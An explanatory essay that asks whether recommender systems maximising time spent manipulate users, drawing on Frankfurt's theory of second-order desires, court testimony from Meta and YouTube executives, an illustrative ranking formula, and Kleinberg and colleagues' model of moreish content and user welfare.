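# Whether recommender systems that maximise time spent manipulate their users

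## The charge against recommender systems that maximise time spent

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on an online service, such as posts, videos or songs. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Netflix and Spotify all depend on one. The company that runs the service decides what its recommender system should optimise for, and it usually earns more the longer people stay. Critics argue that a system which maximises time spent manipulates people by serving their momentary impulses against their longer-term goals. Companies tend to answer that they show people what interests them.

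Suppose a woman opens a video app in bed, meaning to watch for ten minutes before she sleeps, and watches for ninety. Each time a clip ends, the next one begins and is good enough to keep her there, so she never really decides to watch for the extra eighty minutes. In the morning she is tired and annoyed with herself. Nobody lied to her or threatened her, and she could have closed the app at any moment, so it is unclear whether anyone did anything to her.

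A recommender system picks the next clip largely from a record of how the user, and other people who behave like her, responded to earlier ones, as the philosopher Etienne Brown explains in *Recommended Selves* (2025). A novel can also take up a whole evening, but few people would call that manipulation, and the novelist fixes every page before the reader starts. This difference is a reason to ask whether recommender systems manipulate their users, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

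### What people do, say and want on reflection

The record consists of engagement, which is measured behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. To infer what people want from engagement, an owner needs an assumption. The usual one, from economics, is that someone who chooses one thing over another prefers it. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked.

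Recommender systems once used stated preferences more, in the form of ratings. Franklin, Ashton, Gorman and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that developers have widely abandoned ratings because they predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it is not evidence that behaviour is closer to what people want, because ratings were judged by how well they predict behaviour.

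Brown shows that a single piece of behaviour reveals little about what a user wants. Suppose a man scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught his eye even though he thinks the genre is a waste of time. He may have watched it out of loathing, or not watched it at all because his wife started talking to him. The log records twelve seconds in every case, and he will probably get more videos of that kind. The economist Amartya Sen made the same complaint about revealed preference in the 1970s, and thought that introspection and discussion had to supplement the observation of choices.

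Asking people what they want is also unreliable, because they misreport and the wording of a question shifts their answers, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. So the critics usually appeal to a considered preference, which is what a person wants on reflection, including which of her own desires she wants to act on. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, in a 2019 essay calling for work to align recommender systems with users' values, describe it as what people would want to do with more information and more time to deliberate.

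The woman in bed has a revealed preference for ninety minutes. Her stated preference depends on when someone asks. At the start she would say ten minutes, and an hour later she might well say "one more". Her considered preference is harder to determine, and it isn't necessarily ten minutes. On reflection, she might think that half an hour was fine but the last hour was not.

### Desires about desires

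Much of the vocabulary for this goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. People often also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

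Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the second desire but always acts on the first. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire of his own, yet he can intelligibly complain that the force moving him is not his, because he has sided with the other desire. Frankfurt compares him with two other addicts who have the same physical condition. One, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires should move him. The other is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

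Three people could each lie in bed with a phone for ninety minutes, one unwillingly, one gladly and one with no view about it, and no one could tell them apart from an engagement log. The charge that recommender systems serve impulse against longer-term goals fits the unwilling user. It does not obviously apply to the other two.

The comparison is limited because Frankfurt stipulates that his addicts' craving is irresistible, whereas people can resist a clip of a dog on a skateboard. Both cases involve a divided will, but how strong the pull is remains a factual matter. A second-order volition also need not be wise. Frankfurt allows that people form them capriciously, so a woman might disown her taste for silly videos out of snobbery. Ashton and Franklin, who call preferences about preferences "meta-preferences", point out that someone with a guilty pleasure dislikes liking something but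 doesn't necessarily want to stop liking it. They do think meta-preferences are more stable than the preferences they concern. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat right now without changing her wish to be healthy.

Frankfurt also helps answer the retort that she could have closed the app. In a footnote, he imagines that another person made the willing addict an addict by deliberate and calculated work. Both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same instant may each be fully responsible for a light going on. So even if the woman is responsible for her evening, the platform owner may be responsible too. But the footnote doesn't show that the owner is responsible, because Frankfurt supposes the deliberate work that a critic of recommender systems has to prove.

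### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which uses force or threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, lists familiar tactics that fall between the two, such as guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement. The video app gave the woman no argument for staying and imposed no penalty for leaving, so whatever happened to her also falls between persuasion and coercion.

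Many innocent forms of influence are neither persuasion nor coercion. If all such influence counted as manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, only rational persuasion would ever be legitimate, which few people believe. Philosophers have proposed that manipulation differs from other influence of this kind because it is hidden, or because it works by trickery or by pressure, but they have not reached agreement.

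The question of which influences are manipulative is separate from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first the identification question and the second the evaluation question. If the app had used the same methods to keep the woman working on a language course she had resolved to finish, one could consistently say that it manipulated her and that this was all right.

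A defender of recommender systems may object that some clip has to come next, so influence is unavoidable and nobody can be blamed for it. Defenders of "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, have argued the same way about cafeterias, where some dish has to sit at eye level. The encyclopedia entry answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because the need for some ordering does not explain why the system's owner chose a particular one.

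### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in place, the charge looks like this:

1. Platform owners earn from attention.
2. Owners optimise their recommender systems for what earns, and so for time spent.
3. Time spent and users' considered preferences come apart.
4. Where they come apart, the recommender system works on impulse.
5. Influencing people in this way for one's own ends is manipulation.

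*Conclusion:* where time spent and considered preferences come apart, owners who maximise time spent manipulate their users.

Premises 1 and 2 are about companies, so financial accounts, engineering papers and internal documents can confirm or refute them. Premise 2 is at most partly true, because the systems' owners also demote things like fake accounts and clickbait in their rankings. Testing premise 3 requires some measure of what users prefer on reflection, which engagement logs don't contain.

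Premise 4 adds a causal claim to premise 3, though the two are easy to confuse. If the woman stayed up because she was dreading a meeting the next day, her evening still differed from the one she would have preferred on reflection, but the app may just have been the most convenient distraction. The critic has to show that the selection of clips helped keep her up, and that it did so through impulse.

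Premise 5 introduces the word "manipulation" into the argument, and as it stands it is too broad. A baker who lets the smell of fresh bread drift into the street uses people's impulses for his own profit, but hardly anyone would call him a manipulator. Unless something about recommender systems goes beyond what the baker does, perhaps their precision, their persistence or how little of them the user can see, the premise fails.

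The conclusion is narrower than people often make it. It doesn't cover the hours that users are glad to have spent. It also doesn't establish that the manipulation is wrong, which would require a further premise that answers the evaluation question.

### Who has made the charge

Critics accused advertising of manipulation before recommender systems existed. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire". The philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very rarely manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips later gathered a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. Both replies are reasons not to assume without evidence that recommender systems are powerful. In 1971 another economist, Herbert Simon, observed that an abundance of information makes attention scarce, which is the idea behind the later phrase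 "attention economy".

Early critics of that economy included people who had helped to build it. Vendrov and Nixon open their essay with two of these critics. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, warned of the point where technology exceeds human vulnerabilities. Chamath Palihapitiya, once Facebook's vice president for user growth, said that "short-term, dopamine-driven feedback loops" were destroying how society works.

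Vendrov and Nixon made a more measured complaint, that the most popular systems optimise for things that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, which correlate only weakly with what users care about. They estimated that people spent roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, assumed that better-aligned systems would make that time 1 per cent better, and calculated a loss of a million years of healthy life every year. The 1 per cent is a guess, and Vendrov said he had very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything. In 2021 they added that the evidence tying recommender systems to concrete harms, such as damaged relationships or political radicalisation, was "quite weak and speculative", but they did not think their main argument depended on it. Premise 3 doesn't depend on it either, because a person can spend an evening in a way she would not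 endorse and come to no measurable harm.

Premise 5 came mainly from philosophers. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that online manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. One of their examples, which Brown recounts, is a leaked Facebook strategy document about working out when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "overwhelmed". That example concerns ad targeting, so it does not by itself support the charge against maximising time spent. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar made a related argument in 2022. Nick Schuster and Lazar then gave an example closer to the ninety minutes, in which a reader falls for clickbait but would prefer not to be inclined to. In Brown's version of the argument, recommender systems frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely on behaviour from which nobody can infer those desires.

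The computer scientists Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that systems trained to maximise engagement over many interactions, rather than just the next click, have "direct incentives to manipulate users", in particular by shifting what they want towards things that are easier to supply. This version of the charge goes beyond the five premises, which take the woman's desires as they are. Researchers are paying renewed attention to the wider question of whether to serve what users choose or what makes them better off, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026).

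### Two rival diagnoses

One can accept that the woman's evening went wrong and still reject the charge. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, and the host, who sees only an empty bowl, cannot tell the two cases apart. On this diagnosis, platforms misread their users without meaning to. In the paper's formal model, a platform whose only goal is its users' well-being still makes them worse off.

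On this account, premise 3 and much of premise 4 hold, but the "for one's own ends" part of premise 5 does not. Kleinberg and colleagues don't deny that owners seek profit, but they think the problem would remain if owners stopped. Misreading users stops being an excuse, though, once owners learn what users want. If several guests have told a host that they want the chips gone, and he keeps refilling them because he sells the drinks, he is no longer making a mistake.

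The other diagnosis is that platforms give people what they want. In Slow Boring's *The case against Meta*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias reports that this is the prevailing attitude at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. On this view, the company shows people what interests them, and if garbage interests them, that is their own fault. Yglesias calls it absurd to insist that whatever maximises time spent must reflect people's truest preferences. Part of his evidence is that users, including the technology writer Ben Thompson, feel guilty about watching Instagram's short videos. Guilt alone is weak evidence, because people have guilty pleasures they would fight to keep.

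Testifying in a Los Angeles lawsuit in 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, rejected the word "addiction" but accepted that there is "problematic use", which he described as users spending "too much time" on the platform (ABC News, *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial*, 2026). Premise 3 depends on whose standard determines what counts as too much time. If the standard is the user's own considered preference, then time spent is at least sometimes a poor guide to what she wants.

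It matters which diagnosis is right, because the effect of owners understanding their users better depends on it. If the owner has been misreading the woman, he would learn that she wants to be asleep by ten and would let her stop watching. If he profits from her impulses, he could use the same knowledge to find the clip that keeps her up. If she is simply getting what she wants, an owner who withheld the next clip for her own good would be overruling her.

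## How a platform's revenue becomes a ranking score

What the owner of the woman's video app asks his engineers to achieve partly determines whether he misreads her or profits from her impulses. According to premises 1 and 2, owners earn from attention and so optimise for time spent. But there are several steps between a company's revenue and the clip the app shows her, and the aim can shift at any of them. Executives set targets, product teams test changes against some metric, and engineers write the formula that scores each clip.

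### What an extra minute is worth

Lawsuits over harm to young users have made Meta the best-documented case. In the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that advertisers supplied "substantially all" of Meta's revenue in 2024, and that Meta has to maintain or increase its users and their engagement to keep that revenue. She drew this largely from the testimony of Meta's finance chief, Susan Li. Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

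Meta's executives reject the simplest version of premise 1, that more time means more money. Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that this is a misconception. She said that someone who opens Instagram for a few minutes sees fresh ads, while someone who stays for half an hour sees fewer and staler ones (MLex, 2026).

Her point is about how quickly a visit earns money, not how much it earns in total. Suppose the first five minutes of a visit earn Meta four cents and the next twenty-five earn another four. Each later minute earns far less, but the half hour still earns twice as much as the first five minutes alone. Her testimony suggests, though, that six five-minute visits would earn more than one thirty-minute visit. A company in that position would want people to keep checking the app, which is a different habit from staying on it all evening.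 One Meta employee, whom the judge quoted, worried that "driving sessions" gave the company an incentive to make its product more addictive. Critics who look only at time spent may therefore miss part of the incentive.

Owners also care how many years a user stays. In 2018 Meta staff put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old at roughly $270, according to a list of court exhibits published by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026). Lyons testified that only about 2 per cent of revenue comes from teenagers. Both figures can be right, because a teenager who brings in little now may be worth keeping until she has money to spend.

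Subscription services also have an interest in time spent, though a weaker one. Netflix earns the same from a member on an ad-free plan whether they watch for ten minutes or ninety. But members who watch more tend to cancel less. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, then Netflix executives, explained in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the company judged changes by viewing time as well as by cancellations.

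### Targets, tests and launches

In 2012 YouTube switched from rewarding videos mainly for clicks to rewarding them for how long people watched. The change made sense because a misleading title can win a click but can't easily hold a viewer for ten minutes. In 2013 the company set a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*.

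The executive was Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering. He testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, in a trial that ended with a verdict against both YouTube and Meta. He defended the goal as a measure of value to users. The newspaper Dawn quoted him as saying that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time". He also said the company would regard relentless scrolling as a failure, according to Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026).

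Meta also set targets for time spent. In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, set himself a goal of raising time spent by 12 per cent in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). In a 2016 email, later an exhibit in a trial in Oakland, an employee described Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. Zuckerberg testified that the company once had goals for time but deliberately moved away from them to focus on utility, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*.

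The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, also showed jurors more recent "milestones", in which Meta projected that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg disputed Lanier's claims about such benchmarks, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. A company can forecast growth without rewarding anyone for it, although the word "milestone" suggests a target. Plaintiffs' lawyers chose these exhibits, and the clearest are about ten years old, so they are good evidence that Meta and YouTube once treated time spent as a goal in itself, but weaker evidence about what either company does now.

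In their 2025 work on competition in social media, technology-policy researchers Cooper and Arnao list time spent on the app and continued use over time as two key metrics for TikTok.

A target reaches users through decisions about which changes to launch. Companies usually decide by giving a new version of the product to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If the woman's app started the next clip two seconds sooner and the test group watched 1 per cent longer, the team could report a success. Nobody would know if the same change also made people sleep less, unless someone had measured sleep. In 2021 somebody commented on a set of internal YouTube slides: "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" The Tech Oversight Project also lists an undated draft in which YouTube staff admitted that they didn't know whether their break and bedtime reminders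 worked. These are scattered remarks by employees, and the company may have measured more elsewhere or since.

Facebook's change of goal in 2018 is the best evidence that a platform's owner will sometimes accept users spending less time on it. In January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, and said he expected time spent to fall. Weeks later he told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

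The new metric was meant to replace a cruder goal, but it still measured engagement. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described it from internal documents in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like earned one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment thirty. Comments, likes and reshares had been declining before the change, which worried the company. Staff later warned that the new system rewarded outrage, because people comment on what angers them. In 2020, they proposed extending a fix that removed part of the formula for some topics. After a meeting with Zuckerberg, an employee reported that the company would not launch the extension if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, which were what the metric measured.

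### From millions of posts to one screen

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes four stages in how a feed operates, pieced together from company blogs, employees' academic papers, journalism and leaks.

Moderation comes first. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. Candidate generation then cuts a pool of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. Some services take mainly recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others use a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation.

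In the ranking stage, machine-learning models predict how the user will respond to each candidate item, and a formula called the value model combines the predictions into one score. Re-ranking then adjusts the mix, since the highest-scoring items may all be about the same topic. Instagram's Explore page, for example, has penalised successive posts from the same author. The user sees the items that rank highest after this adjustment, often with advertisements that a separate recommender system has picked.

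Engagement also matters before the ranking stage. If a small model that approximates the ranker selects the 500 candidates, a clip that the woman would value on reflection but rarely taps on may never receive a full score, in which case changing the final formula would not get it shown.

The outline still fits at least one large service, X, which has published code for its feed. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale describes the feed as retrieval followed by a ranking model and then a weighted sum. HackerNoon's *Behind the Scenes of Social Feeds* explains that the posts come from accounts a user follows and from accounts she doesn't. Cooper and Arnao report that X predicts likes, reposts and replies, while Facebook and Instagram predict taps and viewing, among other responses, and use different predictions for stories and posts.

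### Scoring two posts

Thorburn and colleagues give an illustrative value model, which Brown reprints:

Score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" is a probability between 0 and 1, and dwell time is how long the user is likely to spend looking at the item. The first four terms predict her behaviour, and the last three, which engineers call integrity signals, estimate what kind of item it is. No company uses exactly these weights.

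Suppose the app has two posts left to order. In one, the woman's cousin announces that she is moving back to town. The other is a compilation of near-misses on motorways, with a title that somewhat oversells it. If we measure dwell time in minutes, and neither post looks like low-quality news or the work of a fake account, the sums might look like this:

| Term | Weight | Cousin: prediction | Cousin: points | Near-misses: prediction | Near-misses: points |
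|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **2.00** | | **1.56** |

The cousin's post ranks first. If the owner doubles the weight on dwell time from 4 to 8 and changes nothing else, the cousin's post rises to 2.80 and the near-misses to 3.56, so the order reverses. Any weight above roughly 5.5 has the same effect. Dropping the clickbait penalty while keeping the weight at 4 would also reverse the order, because the near-misses would then score 2.56.

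The woman's tastes and the predictions about her are the same throughout. Only the owner's view of what her responses are worth has changed. The effect of a weight also depends on the prediction's units. If dwell time were measured in seconds, a weight of 4 would give the near-misses 120 points for dwell time alone, and likes and comments would hardly count. Judging how much a system favours time spent therefore requires knowing the scale of each prediction as well as its weight.

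Owners choose weights in several ways, according to Thorburn and colleagues. They may favour one kind of engagement, as YouTube does with watch time, or give a negative weight to a response such as a tap on "See Fewer Posts Like This". Some owners personalise the weights. Others use an algorithm to search for the weights that most improve an overriding metric, such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

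That last method complicates premise 2. A formula might contain only likes, comments and shares, but its owner could have chosen the weights because users who got that version stayed longer. In that case the system optimises for time even though time is not in the formula. To find out what a recommender system optimises for, one needs to know how its owner chose the weights and which experiments they counted as successes.

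### Reasons for owners to hold back

"No real platform optimizes solely for engagement", as Thorburn and colleagues put it, and the penalties in the formula are one reason. The legal and security publication Lawfare points out that advertisers don't want their ads to appear next to harmful content, so owners have a commercial reason to include the penalties. The penalties show that owners care about more than engagement, but owners may still want as much of users' time as they can get from the items that pass.

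The risk that users will quit is a more serious constraint. Instagram's Adam Mosseri testified that profitable decisions that are bad for people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run. Zuckerberg asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience, according to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*.

Internal research gives this some support. In a 2023 presentation quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Instagram staff called problematic use "a driver of churn", meaning that it makes people leave. Of the teenagers they surveyed, 56 per cent found it hard to manage their time on social media, and those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. TikTok staff wrote in 2021 that the biggest deterrent to use was users' belief that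 the platform was addictive.

An app owner who thinks ahead has a reason to keep a user from coming to hate the app, because she might leave. He loses that reason if she resents the evenings she spends on it but stays. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would look like a loyal customer in a retention report. An owner who maximises retention will reduce regret only to the extent that it makes people leave, and how much it does so is an empirical question.

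Lyons's main claim was that Instagram's algorithm "is not tuned to maximize time spent" but to "drive value for people". The strength of this denial depends on how Meta measures value. Zuckerberg testified to a "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable, and Goodrow defended a target in hours as a measure of value. If a company measures value by use, tuning for value and tuning for use will produce much the same feed. The denial would be stronger if the company had a measure of value that could fall while use rose, and if a fall in that measure could stop a launch. Platforms do survey their users, but according to Cooper and Arnao, they put far more emphasis on predicted engagement because it supplies much more data.

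On this evidence, premise 1 holds for services funded by advertising, though later minutes may earn less. Premise 2 needs rewording, because owners optimise for a mixture in which time spent, return visits and other engagement count heavily, and they deduct points for some things that would drive away users or advertisers. A critic can accept the weaker wording, because the rest of the argument depends only on impulsive use counting in an item's favour.

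### Why rivals may not offer a better feed

In many markets, competition would deal with this. If the woman preferred an app that let her go to sleep, somebody could build one and she could switch.

Cooper and Arnao argue that a new social network can struggle to win users even if its feed is better. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which economists call a network effect, and the first users of a new one find nobody there to follow. People who would prefer the newcomer's design stay where their friends are, and fear of missing out may keep some of them there. A large platform also has more data, so it can predict engagement and target ads more accurately. Since users pay nothing, platform owners compete for advertisers' money, and most existing rivals also sell advertising.

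TikTok has grown enormously since 2020 despite these barriers, which is an obvious objection. Its feed draws on popular videos from the whole platform, so a new user doesn't need friends there. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok found a better way to maximise predicted engagement, and that YouTube and Instagram then launched similar products. They describe a market with many potato chip vendors and few salad bars, adapting Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison with a party guest and a bowl of potato chips.

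The reply is right about which way the market moved, but it weakens part of the case of those who make it. If TikTok could enter the market, a shortage of rivals can't fully explain why feeds look as they do. The shared business model explains more. More rivals with that model might even make things worse, because they would all compete for the same minutes. People may also choose between apps much as they choose between clips. If the woman, tired and in bed, opens whichever app best holds her attention, the market rewards the same impulse that the engagement log records.

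Cooper and Arnao expect that people would pay more for platforms that served their longer-term goals. A sceptic could answer that, if so, someone would already be selling such a service successfully. The lack of a popular one is some evidence of weak demand, though network effects could also keep a service that people want from becoming popular.

Meta has made a similar argument about competition. In August 2026 it settled with dozens of US attorneys general and agreed to limit teenagers by default to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram. The limit will tighten to one hour per app only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar measures (The Star, *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement*, 2026). About $5 billion of the settlement payment is due only if those rivals adopt such measures and also agree to comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen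 Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta justifies these conditions by saying that teenagers whom one app restricts "simply move to another" (Meta, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026).

Meta is not a neutral source, because it benefits if its rivals face the same limits. Its claim also fits poorly with the idea that network effects lock people in, at least for teenagers who already have several apps. Platform owners may be competing quite hard for these teenagers' time. If so, an owner who let a user stop at ten o'clock would lose the revenue from the rest of her evening, which she might spend on a rival's app.

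## How time spent can rise while the user's welfare falls

Premise 3, that time spent and considered preferences diverge, doesn't depend on the owner wanting revenue. Kleinberg and colleagues leave money out of their model and study an owner who cares only about users' welfare but judges it by how long they stay.

### The host and the bowl of chips

The host who refills an empty bowl of chips is relying on revealed preference, but his guest may have mixed feelings about eating more. Kleinberg and colleagues model each person as two decision-makers, as economists who study self-control often do. "System 1" is impulsive and takes the next chip because it is there. "System 2" looks ahead and wants to eat only a certain number, perhaps none. The researchers treat System 2's preferences as the person's actual ones and define welfare by them.

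A platform owner has much finer control over what to offer than a party host, who can put out chips or salad and not much else. The owner can choose from an enormous stock of clips and test which features keep people watching. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the owner to a host who can bioengineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible.

### What a session is worth

Four quantities describe a session in the model:

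- **Item value (v)** is what an average clip is worth to system 2 while she still wants to watch.
- **The outside option (W)** is what she would have gained by spending the same time on something else. For the woman in bed, that is sleep.
- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each clip, that she still wants more. With probability 1 − q she has had enough.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that a clip makes her take the next one without deciding to.

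In the first of the session's two phases, she still wants to watch. She watches one clip for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) clips on average. She gains v from each clip and gives up W to watch it, so the first phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q). Moreishness makes no difference yet, because she would have stayed anyway.

The second phase starts when she has had enough, and it lasts until a clip fails to hold her. She watches at least one unwanted clip with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). These clips are worth nothing to system 2, and each still costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

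Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness appears in both formulas, lengthening the session and reducing welfare. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the woman wants five clips on average. At two minutes each, they would fill the ten minutes she planned.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted clips | Unwanted clips | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
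| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If moreishness rises past 5/6, she stops opening the app, and the session length drops from ten clips to none. System 2 decides whether to open the app, anticipating what system 1 will do once she is there, and beyond that point a visit would leave her worse off than staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever clips differ only in moreishness, the choice that maximises session length leaves the user with zero welfare.

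### Why session length is not enough

Suppose a change to the feed lengthens the user's average session from five clips to six. The new clips may be harder to stop watching, with p rising from 0 to 0.5, which lowers her welfare from 5 to 4. Or they may hold her interest for longer, and then q rises from 0.8 to 5/6 and her welfare from 5 to 6. The feed's owner sees a six-clip session either way. Measuring time more precisely wouldn't help him, because it wouldn't show which clips she wanted.

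Time spent can also rise while welfare falls when the user isn't acting on impulse. For example, a series of instructional videos might take ten clips to explain what five could. If moreishness is zero, span is 0.9 and each clip is worth 1.4, the session lasts ten clips and the user's welfare is 4. She chose every clip because she needed the instructions, but five better clips would have given her a welfare of 5. Here premise 3 is true and premise 4, that the system works on impulse, is false. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the time-maximising content differs from the welfare-maximising content, the time-maximising content is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value per item.

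Moreish content isn't always bad for users, either. In the paper's third example, clips that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable. Suppose the value of a clip is 2 + p, and everything else stays the same:

| Moreishness (p) | Item value (v) | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 9 | 5 |
| about 0.905 | about 2.9 | about 14.5 | 0 |

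The user's welfare peaks at a moreishness of about 0.55, so an owner who removed everything moreish would leave her worse off than one who kept some of it. Up to the peak, her welfare rises with session length. An owner who tested only that range would have good evidence that longer sessions are better for her, even though this stops being true past the peak.

If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising time spent gives users nearly as much welfare as they could get. Whether Premise 3 is true therefore depends on the content of the particular service.

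### Three owners with the same clips

Suppose three owners each have the clips from the first table, which differ only in moreishness. The well-meaning owner wants to maximise the user's welfare but can measure only time. The time-maximiser understands the model perfectly and wants to maximise the time she spends. The welfare-maximiser understands it equally well and wants to maximise her welfare.

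| Owner | Moreishness chosen | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning, measures time | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Time-maximiser | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Welfare-maximiser | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The well-meaning owner and the time-maximiser run the same feed, which leaves the user no better off. With the clips from the second table, both would again choose the same value, about 0.905, while the welfare-maximiser would choose about 0.55. So showing that a feed lengthens sessions and leaves its users worse off doesn't prove that its owner exploits them. That also requires evidence of what the owner knew or intended.

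One kind of evidence is what an owner does when he has a chance to learn more. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for him to find out what kind of content he has:

- He can count visitors as well as minutes. Users differ in what else they could be doing, so as a feed gets more moreish, people with better alternatives leave while those who remain watch for longer.
- He can survey people after a session. If span exceeds moreishness, then beyond a certain point longer sessions go with higher welfare. If moreishness exceeds span, they eventually go with lower welfare.
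- He can insert a suggested break, which gives system 2 a chance to decide. If many people leave at the break, they probably had not been choosing to stay.

A well-meaning owner would act on these results, whereas an owner maximising time spent would use them only to see how far he could go before people left. At least one senior executive knew of the problem in theory. Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube vice president who later defended the billion-hour goal in court, gave feedback on the paper, according to its acknowledgements. This doesn't show that he thought YouTube had the problem.

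A platform's owner can use knowledge of its users either to keep them longer or to help them leave when staying is no longer worthwhile. Lee and Sundaram (2026), in *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks*, simulate users who give too little weight to the effort of viewing one more post, and so tend to stay too long. They compare several feeds, two of which put the posts that interest the user most at the top. The "affinity" feed then keeps showing posts, which maximises the number people see. The "consumer" feed, once the next post is no longer worth the user's while, tries to show her one dull enough to make her leave. The owner needs to know more about users to run the consumer feed than the affinity feed.

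*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of compulsive viewing, built mainly to find ways of reducing it. According to its closing discussion, a company could also use the simulator for growth, by scheduling clips to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout". The time-maximiser does something close to this by stopping at 5/6.

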